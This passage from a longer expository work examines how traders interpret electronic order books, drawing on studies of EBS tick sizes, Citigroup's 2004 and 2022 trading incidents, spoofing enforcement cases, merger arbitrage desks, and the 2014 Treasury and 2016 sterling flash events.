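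EBS added the digit mainly to attract high-frequency traders, firms whose programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. Some smaller platforms already offered them finer prices. In *Human vs. High Frequency Traders in the Interbank FX Market*, Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay (2016) studied the effects on trading in euros against dollars. They had snapshots of the ten best bids and asks, taken every tenth of a second, from before and after both changes. For the first half of 2011, they also had minute-by-minute totals that separated people's trades from computers' trades. The snapshots do not show whether a person or a computer placed an order, so Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay had to infer this from the order's size and the last digit of its price.

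About 80 per cent of human dealers used the new digit in less than a fifth of their orders, according to a 2012 study of EBS by Schmidt that the two economists cite. Before the change, all last digits were about equally common in the snapshots. Afterwards, 28 per cent of best bids ended in 0 and 18 per cent in 1, with the share falling to 2.5 per cent for 9. Among asks, 28 per cent also ended in 0, but 9 was far more common than 1.

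Traders who placed orders just ahead of round prices would produce this pattern, since a bid of 1.39941 beats a bid of 1.39940 and an ask of 1.39939 beats an ask of 1.39940. Lallouache and Abergel (2013), in *Tick Size Reduction and Price Clustering in a FX Order Book*, also found orders bunched at the old prices and halfway between them. They attribute this mainly to manual traders who had kept to the old price steps.

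Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay explain how a program could profit from the habit. Suppose a human dealer bids for €9 million at 1.39940. The program bids for €2 million at 1.39941, so it buys first, and then offers the euros at 1.39945. If somebody takes the offer, the program earns $80. If the price starts to fall, the program can sell to the human dealer, who is still bidding 1.39940, and lose only $20. With the old step, it would have had to bid 1.3995 to buy first and could have lost $200.

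This works only if the human dealer's bid is still there when the program needs it. Human dealers placed larger orders than programs did and seldom cancelled them. More than half of their orders led to a trade, compared with about 8 per cent of high-frequency traders' orders.

The screen now showed better prices for smaller amounts:

| | Step of 0.0001 | Step of 0.00001 | Step of 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
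| Average spread, in dollars per euro | 0.00015 | 0.00013 | 0.00010 |
| How often the spread was a single step | More than 50% of the time | About 1% | 15–20% |
| Share of buyer-initiated trades that were for €1 million | 57% | 72% | 65% |

The old step seems to have kept the spread artificially wide, since more than half the time it could not get any narrower. But with the finer step, the quantities available at the best prices shrank. The share of best bids that were for €1 million rose from 16 to 61 per cent, while the share for more than €10 million fell from 11 to 0.7 per cent. The order size needed to move the price by 0.0001 fell from 15 to 20 million to 10 to 15 million. A dealer with €1 million to sell benefited from the narrower spread, but one with €15 million to sell could no longer judge the cost from the best bid.

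Other things also changed in 2011, so Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay compared the euro-dollar spread with spreads in three currency pairs whose price steps stayed the same that March. The euro-dollar spread fell by about 0.00003 relative to two of them, but by only 0.000007 relative to the pound-dollar spread in the hourly data. They report all three results as significant at the 1 per cent level, but the last one is not. They admit that the comparison pairs are imperfect, because dealers traded them mainly on Reuters.

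The reversal in 2012 is weaker evidence, because EBS changed the comparison pairs at the same time. Markets Media reports that EBS also revised its targets for how many of a trader's quotes should lead to trades. The narrower spread in early 2013 could therefore have several causes.

After March 2011, deals with a person on both sides fell from about 15 to 10 per cent of the total, while deals between two computers rose from 30–35 to 40–45 per cent. In a thesis on the same market, Mahmoodzadeh reports that manual traders lost their place at the front of the order book and waited longer for their orders to be filled. They became more willing to accept someone else's price instead of waiting for a trade at their own.

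Some of this may be part of a longer trend. *The evolution of price discovery in an electronic market* (Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes, 2020) covers ten years of trading on EBS, during which orders that people placed for immediate execution lost much of their influence on where prices settled.

In *What Makes HFTs Tick?*, Chaboud, Dao and colleagues (2025) studied both changes in the price step and found that the finer step mainly led high-frequency traders to accept other people's prices more often. With more possible prices, the best price moves more often. Every move is a signal, and a program can react to one from 1.39941 to 1.39943 before a slower trader has adjusted an order. Fast traders often profited from this at slower traders' expense. The spot market also became less important, relative to futures, as the place where prices first reflected new information.

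This explanation helps account for a result that puzzled Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay. Deals in which a computer accepted a person's price became a larger share of the total after March 2011. That share should have fallen if programs had only been jumping ahead of human dealers. It would rise if programs had become quicker to trade against outdated human orders.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on liquidity, or how easy it was to trade. CAIA's *Tick Size and High-Frequency Trading*, which summarises an earlier draft of the study by Chaboud, Dao and colleagues, reports no substantial change in liquidity, whereas Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay found a much thinner order book. A narrower spread and smaller quantities can partly offset each other, so whether trading became easier may depend on the size of the trade.

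Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay give two reasons why human dealers avoided the fifth digit. They were used to four, and the smallest price step on €1 million was now worth $10 instead of $100. Speed may also have mattered, because by the time a dealer had typed 1.39941, a program could already be bidding 1.39942. The data cannot show which reason mattered most, but the same rule clearly affected people and programs very differently.

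Manual traders had opposed the new digit from the start, according to FX Markets' *EBS reversal on decimals brings relief among traders*. EBS consulted its users at length before reversing the change. Its chief executive, Gil Mandelzis, said that decimals were "not optimal for the type of market we are running".

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

Dealers also have to check their own orders on screen before sending them. One well-documented failure of such a check happened in share trading. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. The FCA and the PRA, the two UK regulators that fined the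 bank, each reconstruct what the trader saw next in a *Final Notice* (2024).

One field on the form should have revealed the mistake by multiplying the units by the index price. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million. Other fields had the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time. The PRA counts 65 "hard" warnings, about orders that the system would stop whatever the trader did, and 646 "soft" ones, which the trader could dismiss. Both kinds were in the same list. The warning about the value of the whole basket was at the very bottom and, because of the missing price feed, gave no figure. The trader could choose between "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and clicked on the override without scrolling down.

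The hard limits removed $248 billion of orders. A final confirmation box showed the correct total for the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

At that last click, the correct figure was in a short table and the trader still missed it, so it is hard to blame the error entirely on the length of the list. After seeing the expected 58 million and dismissing hundreds of warnings, the trader may have treated one more box as a formality, though the notices do not give the trader's own explanation. The FCA regards the lack of a hard limit on the value of the whole basket as the critical failure. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013.

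An algorithm began to sell the shares in small portions. It sold $1.4 billion worth on exchanges across Europe in just under fourteen minutes, and a broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within the first five minutes. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. A monitoring screen showed the desk covering for it 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the desk did not pass them on. Its staff were calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling.

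The trader found the mistake on a different screen, which showed the desk's overall position. The desk should have held about $1.1 billion, but the screen showed that it owed $800 million and that the figure was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, and the bank lost $48 million. Eleven days later, Citigroup gave the London desk a hard limit of $4 billion on the value of a basket.

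## How do dealers read intentions into anonymous numbers?

Dealers would like to know who placed an order and what that person will do next, but an electronic order book shows neither. An offer of 500 contracts may come from a fund that has another 5,000 to sell, or from someone who plans to cancel it in two seconds. Zaloom watched traders try to tell such cases apart when she trained in 2000 at a London futures firm she calls Perkins Silver.

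### Learning to trade at Perkins Silver

The founders of Perkins Silver had learned to trade in the Chicago futures pits. Their London office opened next door to LIFFE, the London futures exchange, as LIFFE was closing its pits. Many of the sixty or so traders already at the firm's screens came from LIFFE's floor or from currency dealing by telephone. In September 2000 Zaloom joined eight other recruits, most of them recent graduates. She was there to study the dealing room and to trade in it.

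The recruits spent their mornings in class and their afternoons on a simulator, buying and selling imaginary cotton futures in New York and London. The simulator added up their wins and losses in rounds, like a video game, and one trainer told them to play real video games at home. Later they practised on recorded prices from LIFFE. They had to learn to spot an opportunity and click before it disappeared, without confusing the mouse's two buttons. Even experienced traders sometimes "fat-fingered" an order, entering it by mistake, and had to close the unwanted position before the loss grew.

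A recording could help recruits learn to read the screen and enter orders, but the traders in it couldn't react to them. If a recruit offered 1,000 contracts, the price still moved exactly as it had on the day. The recruits could find out how rivals responded to them only when they began to trade live with the firm's money.

The managers hired women, members of ethnic minorities and graduates partly because they believed that people's backgrounds shaped how they read the market, so a mixed group would find more ways to profit. Zaloom calls this notion crude, but it does assume that the numbers need interpreting.

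### From voices to quantities

In a trading pit, traders could see who each number came from. According to *Humming the Wedding March*, MacKenzie's review of Zaloom's book, they had often stood beside one another for years and knew who traded in large amounts. They noticed when a broker with a big, predictable customer walked in, watched for fidgeting, and listened for a voice that went from what Zaloom calls "controlled loud" to "panic loud".

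A futures trader's screen reduced all this to a blue bar of bids and a red bar of offers, with a constantly changing quantity at each price. Traders could install a program that generated artificial crowd noise based on the pace of trading, but it could seem a poor substitute.

Zaloom (2003), in *Ambiguous Numbers*, argues that the pit and the screen both represent the market in numbers that traders have to interpret. Each technology gives the numbers a different form, and so changes what traders do with them. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Trading Digits*, another review of her book, the designers of electronic markets wanted to remove faces and voices so that traders would work from "pure" information about supply and demand. But traders found characters in the changing quantities and gave them names.

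The dealers paid most attention to sudden jumps in the quantity on offer at one price. If it went from 471 to 971, they took this as a sign that a big player had arrived. Several small traders who happened to act together would be unlikely to add exactly 500 contracts, so one person typing a round number is a better explanation. In ten-year German bond futures, 500 contracts represent €50 million of bonds. But the jump alone doesn't show that this person really wants to sell that much, or that more selling will follow.

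One of the characters was the "Spoofer", who entered large orders without wanting to trade most of them. MacKenzie uses the word for a type of trader. The screen gave no names, so traders at Perkins Silver could not tell whether they faced one Spoofer or several.

### "The Germans" and "Chicago"

The traders also divided their opponents by nationality. From 7 a.m. to 1 p.m., they believed they were trading mainly against "the Germans", whom they considered dishonest and inflexible. They often complained that the timing of price moves showed the Germans had inside information from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, or from the banks that set the rates on German bonds.

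At 1 o'clock "Chicago" started trading. Traders at Perkins Silver admired the Chicago traders as aggressive and skilful, and said the market became "more interesting" when they joined. Several of Perkins Silver's most successful traders came to work only shortly before then. One of the best earners, a woman Zaloom calls Pat, usually left by 3.

Dealers got some help from a loudspeaker. While the Chicago bond pits were open, a man standing beside one called out bids and offers over a cable line and occasionally named a bank, which the screen did not do. The traders found the big banks so predictable that "Merrill's a seller" became a running joke.

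These characters complicate Knorr Cetina's idea that dealers interact with the market as if it were another party. Her Zurich dealer described the market as one greater being, while traders at Perkins Silver saw their opponents as groups of people with habits. This suggests that traders prefer human rivals, even when they have to make up most of what they believe about them.

### Were the traders right?

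Zaloom wanted to know how traders interpret numbers, and her argument doesn't require their interpretations to be correct, but a trader with money at stake needs them to be. Some beliefs were easy to check. For example, the screen showed whether more contracts changed hands after 1 o'clock. It is less certain that the skill of Chicago traders explained the livelier afternoons, because American economic figures often come out at 1.30 London time and would increase trading even if those traders had no special skill. Comparing afternoons with and without American figures would help to separate the two effects.

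There are more reasons to doubt the suspicion about the Germans. The traders' only evidence was the timing of price movements, and German banks may have moved first because they followed German news more closely or had more clients who dealt in these bonds. A trader who has just lost money also has a motive to think that the other side cheated. Eurex, the exchange where these futures traded, knew which member entered each order, so it could have checked whether German banks traded in the right direction just before Bundesbank announcements more often than other members did.

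Profits don't show whether traders read the numbers correctly either. Pat did well, but in a room of sixty traders a few will do well by luck. Freddie, who had come from the LIFFE floor, made £800 in his best month on screen. One manager thought only 5 to 10 per cent of pit traders would succeed in electronic trading. Those who failed may have misread the numbers, or read them correctly but clicked too late.

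A fairer test would be for a trader to write down a prediction every time a quantity jumped and count how often the price then moved as expected. Without such a record, the trader is likely to remember the large seller who pushed the price down and forget the times a quantity jumped and the price didn't move.

Accurate predictions wouldn't prove that dealers can read intentions. If everyone takes a jump from 471 to 971 as a sign that a big seller has arrived, they will sell, and the price will fall whether or not there is a big seller. In that case, dealers know how other traders react to the number, which is worth money, but they don't know who entered the order.

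Traders could test a suspected bluff by trading against it. If a trader thinks a bid for 1,000 contracts comes from a spoofer, he can sell to the bidder. If he is right, the bidder owns contracts he never wanted and has to sell them, and the trader buys back at a lower price. If the bid is genuine, the buyer goes on buying and the trader loses. MacKenzie describes this as a move for the brave and well financed. A more cautious trader could "ride the spoofer's tail" by trading at the same favourable prices the spoofer was after. Neither test is perfect, because a genuine buyer may also get scared and withdraw when somebody sells heavily to him.

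Dealers elsewhere had better sources. A Zurich dealer could type to a friend at another bank and ask who was buying. MacKenzie adds that brokers who handle large deals by voice aren't supposed to name their clients, but may describe one as "a big German". Some traders identify themselves in anonymous orders by bidding for 10,000,467 shares instead of 10 million, so that anyone who knows the code can tell from the 467 who is trading.

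### How a false order moves a price

Spoofing works because traders look for intentions in the order book. MacKenzie (2015) points out in *Spoofing* that both experienced human traders and trading programs watch the book for signs of supply and demand, and often cut their asking prices when there are many more offers than bids.

Suppose traders are bidding 114.50 for 300 contracts in the ten-year German future, and others are offering 280 contracts at 114.51. Each step of 0.01 is worth €10 per contract. A trader who wants 50 contracts could buy them at once at 114.51. Instead he bids for 50 at 114.50 and then offers 2,000 at 114.52, which he doesn't intend to sell. The screen now shows 350 contracts wanted and 2,280 on offer. Traders who own contracts expect the price to fall, so they sell at 114.50 before it does. After they have sold 350, the trader has his 50, and he cancels the large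 offer. He has saved €500, and he can do the same in the other direction a minute later.

If somebody buys all the trader's offers before he cancels them, he owes €200 million of bonds, and each further rise of 0.01 in the price costs him €20,000. His offers are as firm as any others while they stand, so other traders are wrong only about how long he means to leave them there.

Traders in the Chicago pits bluffed in much the same way, and a former pit trader told MacKenzie that others in some ways admired it. In *Spoofing*, MacKenzie (2022) traces how this once valued skill became a crime that can lead to jail. He gives most weight to the decision to use criminal law, but also points to the move to electronic trading and Congress's response to the financial crisis. Milder penalties remain common. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2026), fined a New York trader $200,000 and banned him from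 trading for a month for spoofing Treasury bond futures about fifty times.

### Ten seconds in the Treasury market

A case at TD Securities, the New York securities arm of a Canadian bank, shows how other traders respond to such orders. The SEC (2024) found that the head of the firm's Treasury desk had spoofed the market in US government bonds hundreds of times between April 2018 and May 2019. It described one sequence in ten-year notes at 8.43 am on 8 May 2019.

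The trader first entered an "iceberg" order to buy $400 million of notes. An iceberg, which the platform allowed, shows only a small part of the order, and when someone fills that part, the system displays another. He made the full size of his sell orders visible to everybody.

| Seconds after 8.43 | What the trader did | What others then sold him |
|---|---|---|
| 21.3 | Entered the $400 million iceberg | Nothing for two seconds |
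| 23.3 | Offered $800 million | $101 million |
| 26.4 | Offered another $800 million | $38 million |
| 28.8 | Offered another $600 million | $37 million |
| 31.3 | Cancelled all three offers | Nothing |
| 34.1 | Cancelled the rest of the iceberg | – |

Nobody sold to him before the first large offer, but somebody did within 12 to 18 thousandths of a second after each of the three. The US Department of Justice's charge against the firm, *United States of America v. TD Securities (USA) LLC* (2024), puts the first gap at only 46 millionths of a second. No person could have reacted that fast on either timing. The first to be fooled each time must have been programs that, like the traders at Perkins Silver, took a large quantity on offer as a sign that the price would fall.

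The US Department of Justice gives the first offer price as $101.6875 per $100 of notes and the purchase price as $101.671875. On $176 million, the difference is $27,500. The SEC puts the firm's profit from all the spoofing at $400,000 or more, and ordered TD to give this up with interest and pay a $6.5 million penalty.

The SEC also faulted TD for failing to supervise the trader. The firm had no system for detecting spoofing in Treasuries. In October 2018 a trading platform told TD about a suspicious pattern. TD asked the trader for an explanation, passed it on and took no further action. When another platform sent data the following May, TD suspended him the next day and later dismissed him.

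Unlike other traders, the platforms could see that one user had entered both the hidden purchase and the visible sales. Cancelled orders alone would have been weak evidence, since high-frequency firms cancel most of theirs for ordinary reasons. An order is spoofing only if the trader meant to cancel it when he placed it, which MacKenzie notes is hard to prove. The evidence is more convincing when the same user repeats a sequence, as the SEC says this trader did about eight seconds later. TD settled with the SEC, but the findings don't bind the trader. He was still awaiting trial in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-TD Bank Trader Nadarajah Banned While Awaiting Spoofing Trial* (2026).

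### Citigroup sells €11 billion of bonds in 18 seconds

A display can mislead even when every order on it is genuine. On 2 August 2004, Citigroup's traders in London took almost every nearby bid on MTS, an electronic platform where dealers traded European government bonds with one another. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, reconstructed the trade in a June 2005 notice.

MTS required its market makers to post firm bids and offers in certain bonds for a minimum time each day, while nobody had to quote on Eurex. MTS screens therefore showed large bids at any moment, whether or not the dealers behind them were keen to buy.

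By July 2004 Citigroup had encouraged its government bond desk to take more risk. One of its traders worked out that he could add up all the firm bids on MTS. An e-mail of 20 July set out the basic plan to "drive up" the price of futures and then sell bonds to all the bidders at once. Traders normally had to enter such orders one by one, so the desk adapted its software to send them all together, and called the strategy "Dr Evil".

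Between 9.12 and 10.29 that day, the traders bought 66,214 futures, mostly on ten-year and five-year German bonds, or about 18 per cent of all trading in those futures at the time. The ten-year future rose from about 114.25 to 114.61. Banks calculated bond prices from the futures, so bids for bonds rose as well. Someone watching the screen saw strong demand, but couldn't see that much of it came from one bank that was about to sell.

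Just before 10.29, the software sent 188 sell orders for 119 different bonds in 18 seconds. It sold €11.3 billion on MTS, nearly as much as the platform traded on an average day. Citigroup sold another €1.5 billion elsewhere.

Citigroup's traders misread their own screens too. They needed to sell €8 to 9 billion and could see bids for €11 to 12 billion, but they assumed 20 to 30 per cent of their orders would fail. Hardly any did. When no confirmations appeared for about 20 seconds, the traders concluded that the software hadn't worked and ran it again for the five-year bonds. They ended up owing €3.8 billion of bonds, and nobody on the desk realised until about 10.40. At 11.25 they bought the bonds back. Because prices had fallen, the mistake added to their profit of $18.2 million.

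Between 10.25 and 10.35, the amount dealers were quoting in the 119 bonds fell from €12.4 billion to €195 million. In a sample of seven bonds, the number of dealers quoting fell from between 13 and 23 per bond to four at most, and five had no quotes. Their prices dropped by 0.15 to 0.37 per cent. Most regained about half of this within an hour, but some dealers stayed away for up to three days.

The €12.4 billion was an accurate total of firm quotes, but it overstated how much dealers wanted to buy because it counted the same willingness to take risk many times. Suppose a dealer bids for €5 million in each of 100 bonds. If someone sells him €5 million of one bond, he can lower his other bids or sell futures to reduce the risk. He is prepared to buy €5 million or perhaps €20 million in total, but if someone accepts every bid within a few seconds, he owns €500 million.

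The regulator took away the profit, £9,960,860, and fined Citigroup another £4 million. It faulted the bank for carelessness and weak controls but did not accuse it of manipulation, and found that the strategy's success had not depended on "distortive behaviour". That finding is hard to reconcile with the e-mail's talk of driving up futures, though the e-mail's writer wasn't one of the traders who carried out the plan, and not all of those traders had seen it.

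MTS and many governments were outraged, but other bond traders were more divided, according to GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*. Varma (2005), in *FSA order on Citigroup misguided*, argues that the trades exposed serious flaws in the market and that the fine was wrong, since the dealers had posted firm bids and Citigroup had accepted them. In *Decision Regarding The Complaint* (2005), the MTS Wise Men Committee, the platform's appeals board, found no major disruption on the day itself but still suspended Citigroup from the Italian MTS market for a month. Two days after the trade, MTS had brought in an emergency limit on how much could trade within two minutes, which it dropped on 10 September.

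## What do dealers miss when they all watch the same screens?

Citigroup's traders misled other dealers on MTS through a planned strategy, but dealers can also mislead one another without planning to. If many of them overlook the same danger, the price on every screen reflects their mistake, and a dealer who has also overlooked it and checks the price for a second opinion will find it consistent with their own view.

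The closest study of how this happens is about shares, not currencies or bonds. For *From dissonance to resonance* (2012), Beunza and Stark observed traders at a large investment bank in Lower Manhattan who bet on company mergers. They visited the bank, which they call International Securities, more than sixty times between autumn 1999 and spring 2003.

### How a share price becomes a probability

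Suppose a company offers half of one of its own shares for each share in another company. The buyer's shares cost $40, so the offer is worth $20. The target's shares cost $15 before the announcement and cost $19 now. If the merger goes through, they will be worth $20. If it fails, they will probably fall back to $15. Let p be the probability that traders as a group give to the merger. Then the price should be

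19 = 20p + 15(1 − p)

which gives p = (19 − 15)/(20 − 15) = 0.8. Traders call this the implied probability. If the $1 gap between price and offer shrinks to 50 cents, it rises to 0.9, and if the gap grows to $2, it falls to 0.6. A trader who personally puts the chance at 90 per cent expects to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $4 = 50 cents a share by buying at $19.

*Tools of the trade*, Beunza and Stark's 2004 study of the same bank, gives a simpler formula: the target's price equals the value of the offer times the probability that the merger succeeds. This formula treats the target's shares as worthless if the merger fails, so the probability here would be 19/20, or 95 per cent. Either version works only if people who follow mergers set the price and the price moves for reasons connected with the merger. Option dealers similarly use prices to work out how much fluctuation other people expect, and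 bond dealers use them to work out what interest rates other people expect.

The merger traders made their own estimate before they looked at the market's. They read the terms of the deal, looked for obstacles and compared the deal with past mergers in a database that Max, the senior trader, had built over years. Then they watched the gap on a Bloomberg chart. In March 2003, while the bank HSBC was buying the American lender Household, the gap jumped on news that Household was shredding documents, which reminded traders of the Enron scandal. A trader who had missed the news would have seen from the chart that something was worrying the others.

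On 27 March 2003, Beunza and Stark watched the desk prepare a trade in Whitman, a vocational school company that a rival, Career Education, had just offered to buy. The traders found no serious obstacle to the merger and bid for 10,000 shares soon after Whitman opened. At noon the gap was still 10 per cent, wide enough to suggest that other traders either knew of a problem or hadn't noticed the deal. "Are we missing something?" Max asked. They searched a news database and found nothing new. One of the traders phoned a broker at the exchange, who told him that hardly anyone was making the usual merger trade. Max decided that his rivals had overlooked the deal and ordered another 10,000 shares. The merger went through in July, and the desk earned an annualised return of 17 per cent.

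The chart made Max doubt his estimate, but it would have shown the same wide gap whether his rivals were worried or absent. He needed a telephone call, one of Knorr Cetina's "pipes", to find out which. His trade shows that traders can use other people's opinions as a reason to search harder, not only as something to copy, though one profitable trade doesn't prove that such checks are profitable on average.

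### General Electric and Honeywell

The same check failed badly in 2001. General Electric had agreed to buy Honeywell, another big American company, and the main threat to the deal was Mario Monti, the European competition commissioner. The European Commission had never blocked a merger that American regulators had approved, so the traders found no warning in their records of past deals. In late February, the number of press articles mentioning both Honeywell and Monti jumped, but the gap between the two companies' share prices barely moved. On 12 June the Commission said it firmly opposed the deal. Honeywell's shares fell by more than 10 per cent, and merger traders lost about $2.8 billion.

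International Securities lost $6 million. The manager of its trading room told Beunza and Stark that "everyone's database lacked a field" for refusal by European regulators. Other firms had overlooked the same danger, and their purchases helped keep the gap narrow. The narrow gap seemed to confirm Max's estimate, so the manager encouraged him to bet six million "instead of four million". Beunza and Stark call this "resonance", in contrast to the "dissonance" that led Max to investigate in the Whitman case.

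Agreement among traders is more reassuring when they reached it independently, but the price on the screen doesn't show whether they did. Suppose each of ten traders has a one-in-ten chance of missing a danger. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same database, it is one in ten.

Beunza and Stark think the losses would have been much smaller if traders had not checked their estimates against the price. Judging by the manager's figures, the effect on his own desk seems more modest. If they refer to the amount at risk, the desk would have lost $4 million anyway, and the false reassurance cost it another $2 million. Beunza and Stark weren't on the trading floor that day. They reconstructed the case from press reports and later interviews, in which Max agreed with the explanation they put to him.

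A failed merger doesn't by itself show that traders were overconfident. If they were right to think it 95 per cent likely, one in twenty mergers like it should still fail. The price's weak reaction to the press coverage in February is stronger evidence, because anyone could read about the danger. Atticus Global, a New York hedge fund, could see the same prices as everyone else, but it bet against Honeywell as part of a strategy of betting against mergers when other traders were most confident, and made 10 per cent.

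### Desks with different screens

The 2004 study describes how International Securities tried to avoid this kind of mistake. About 160 people worked in the room, and no two traders had the same screens. The merger desk plotted gaps between share prices, while the convertible bond desk used a model to value the holder's right to exchange a bond for shares. Beunza and Stark point out that such tools show traders some things and hide others. The manager therefore banned high stacks of monitors so that people could see the rest of the room, and moved traders to new seats about every six months.

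A trader called Tom ran a program that bought and sold shares. Coloured squares on his screen showed how quickly his orders were getting through. He also listened to the desks around him, and if he heard "screams of agony", he might stop the program even though the squares were green. The bank had four traders running such programs and kept them apart. A senior trader explained that if they talked too much, their programs might become alike and all lose money together.

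In the study's clearest case of shared error, a fault at Reuters delayed share prices at some banks while futures prices arrived on time. If a share index rose from 1,000 to 1,010, for example, a delayed screen would still show 1,000 beside a futures price of 1,010, making the shares look cheap. Traders at one bank bought heavily for this reason. A rival, International Securities, had up-to-date prices, sold while they were buying, and made $2 million in an hour. Anyone with the late prices was likely to make the same mistake, however carefully they calculated.

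But the traders in this room also lost $6 million on Honeywell. Colleagues at other desks could warn Max that a share was hard to borrow, and he might learn from a burst of swearing nearby that a deal was in trouble. No desk, however, was watching for the danger that caused this loss. Having different screens protects traders from a danger only if it shows up on somebody's screen or in somebody's reading.

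Currency and bond dealers rarely get clear evidence that they were wrong. Merger traders eventually do, because a merger happens or fails largely regardless of what they think. The closest currency and bond dealers come is when a price moves sharply without news and returns within minutes.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury note fell from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent in just over six minutes. Five minutes later it was back at 1.99. Since prices rise when yields fall, the note's price had jumped by roughly 1.4 per cent. A trader who owed $100 million of these notes would have been about $1.4 million worse off at 9.39 a.m. New York time, and would have recovered most of that by 9.45.

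The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), written by staff from five US agencies, reconstructs that morning. At 8.30 the government published retail sales figures that were slightly worse than expected. A surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes. Many investors had bet on rising yields and were buying to get out of those bets. Over the next hour the order books thinned, and between 9.30 and 9.45 the depth in ten-year notes was about a fifth of its average for that time of day.

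A dealer who watched only the best prices would hardly have noticed. The average spread in the futures market that day was 1.2 price steps, compared with about 1.05 on calm days, because non-bank trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but quoted them for much smaller amounts. Trading was also six to ten times as heavy as usual, which could easily look like a sign of a healthy market. But anyone trading $100 million of notes, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to accept prices far from the best one.

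Some of the trading changed no firm's position, because large trading firms run several programs at once and one may buy from another at the same firm. While prices were rising, such trades made up 14.9 per cent of trading in ten-year notes, compared with 5.6 per cent on the staff's comparison days. They also accounted for nearly a fifth of the amount by which trades started by buyers exceeded those started by sellers. Anyone who took every trade as a sign of demand would therefore have overestimated demand. The staff couldn't establish whether this helped to move the price.

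Bank dealers reacted by quoting much wider spreads, and for short periods they offered few or no notes for sale to other dealers. Some firms switched off their automatic quotes and went back to trading manually or by telephone.

A display rule might have affected the price. Traders of Treasury futures could see only ten prices on each side of the order book. As the price of the thirty-year future rose, large sell orders that had been outside that range became visible. The price began to fall at about the same time, 9.39. Most of these orders never traded, because the price didn't reach them. If these orders caused the fall, it was because people or programs saw them and expected the price to drop.

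The coincidence is weaker evidence than it seems, though. As a price rises, each step brings higher offers into view, so the last new offers always appear near the peak, whatever ends the rise. The evidence would be stronger if the price had usually turned when similar orders came into view on other days.

The staff found no single cause for the price rise, and its timing remains unexplained. They found no exceptionally large order that might have been a typing error, and few stop-loss orders. Investors' retreat from bets on rising yields helps explain the day as a whole, but their positions changed only modestly during the twelve minutes. The thin order book made prices easier to move. Some trading programs also bought as the price rose, mostly to increase their positions rather than to reduce risk.

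### Sterling after midnight

Two years later the pound fell further and faster. The official account, the BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), includes detailed analysis from the Bank of England and relies mainly on data from the Reuters electronic broker and the Chicago futures exchange.

| London time | Dollars per pound on Reuters | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | 1.2600 | Heavy selling began |
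| 00:07:11 | 1.2494 | Traders had exchanged £252 million for dollars in eight seconds |
| 00:07:15 | 1.2400 | Chicago paused sterling futures for ten seconds, and spreads widened sharply |
| 00:07:34 | 1.2000 | Bids had run out on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | 1.1491 | The lowest trade on Reuters |
| About 00:20 | About 1.23 | Prices settled |

Someone who sold £10 million at the bottom received about $1.1 million less than they would have 38 seconds earlier. The parties later cancelled or repriced some of these trades.

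For the first eleven seconds, the screens gave a fair picture of an orderly market, with a lot of selling but little change in spreads. After that, they became much less useful. At times the Reuters order book contained no bids for pounds. In Chicago, futures hit their lower limit for the day, 1.2217, at 00:07:29. For two minutes nobody could trade them below that price, even while the pound itself was changing hands at 1.15. Dealers who used futures as a guide therefore saw the limit on their screens rather than an estimate of what the pound was worth.

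Before such a fall, screens can also exaggerate how much dealers want to buy. Dealers often post the same bid on several platforms and withdraw the others as soon as somebody trades on one. A dealer who wants £5 million may bid for it on four platforms, so a display that adds up the bids shows £20 million. If someone sells him £5 million, the other £15 million disappears. Traders call this a "liquidity mirage". On MTS, Citigroup sold so quickly that dealers had no time to withdraw such bids. In this case, the programs could usually withdraw them in time, so the seller bore the consequences.

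In response to the fall, some firms kept quoting at wider spreads. Others stopped for between two minutes and half an hour, and many of their systems needed a person to restart them. Firms also differed in whether they stopped voice or electronic trading first. Traders worried that they might get into trouble for dealing at prices so far from normal.

BIS attributes the fall to several causes, with the time of day playing a significant part. Dealers who have sold options may have to sell more pounds as the pound falls to limit their risk, and some clients had left orders to sell at set prices. At the twelve most active banks, this hedging and these client orders could have produced up to £3.5 billion of sales during the fall. Total trading on Reuters and in Chicago was only a little over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the fall, so not all of those sales can have taken place there, but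 even some of them would have mattered.

Early commentators blamed the pound's fall on a Financial Times article about French president François Hollande's demand for tough Brexit negotiations. The BIS rejects the article as the trigger because it appeared at 00:07:13, ten seconds after the pound began falling, and Hollande's remarks were already public. The BIS could not rule out a typing error or deliberate manipulation, but had little hard evidence for either.

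Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, used the past relation between orders and price movements to estimate that the sales on Reuters alone should have lowered the pound by 1.03 to 2.87 per cent. This is enough to explain the fall of 1.8 per cent in the opening seconds, but it leaves some 6 to 8 percentage points of the whole fall unexplained.

### How much of this was due to screens?

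The unexplained part includes the effects of missing bids, inexperienced staff and pauses in futures trading, as well as any effect of the screens. Noss and colleagues admit that they can't say how much each contributed. Their data also come from a platform that normally handles only 5 to 10 per cent of trading between pounds and dollars, so the data leave out much of the selling elsewhere.

Comparing the two events helps to rule out some explanations as general ones:

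| | Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Busy New York morning | Just after midnight in London |
| Pauses in futures trading | None | Several |
| Spreads | Stayed fairly narrow | Widened dramatically |
| Large gaps between successive prices | Very few | Many |
| Most speculators had bet on | The opposite of what happened | What happened |
| Recovery of the order book | Several days | Largely by the next day |

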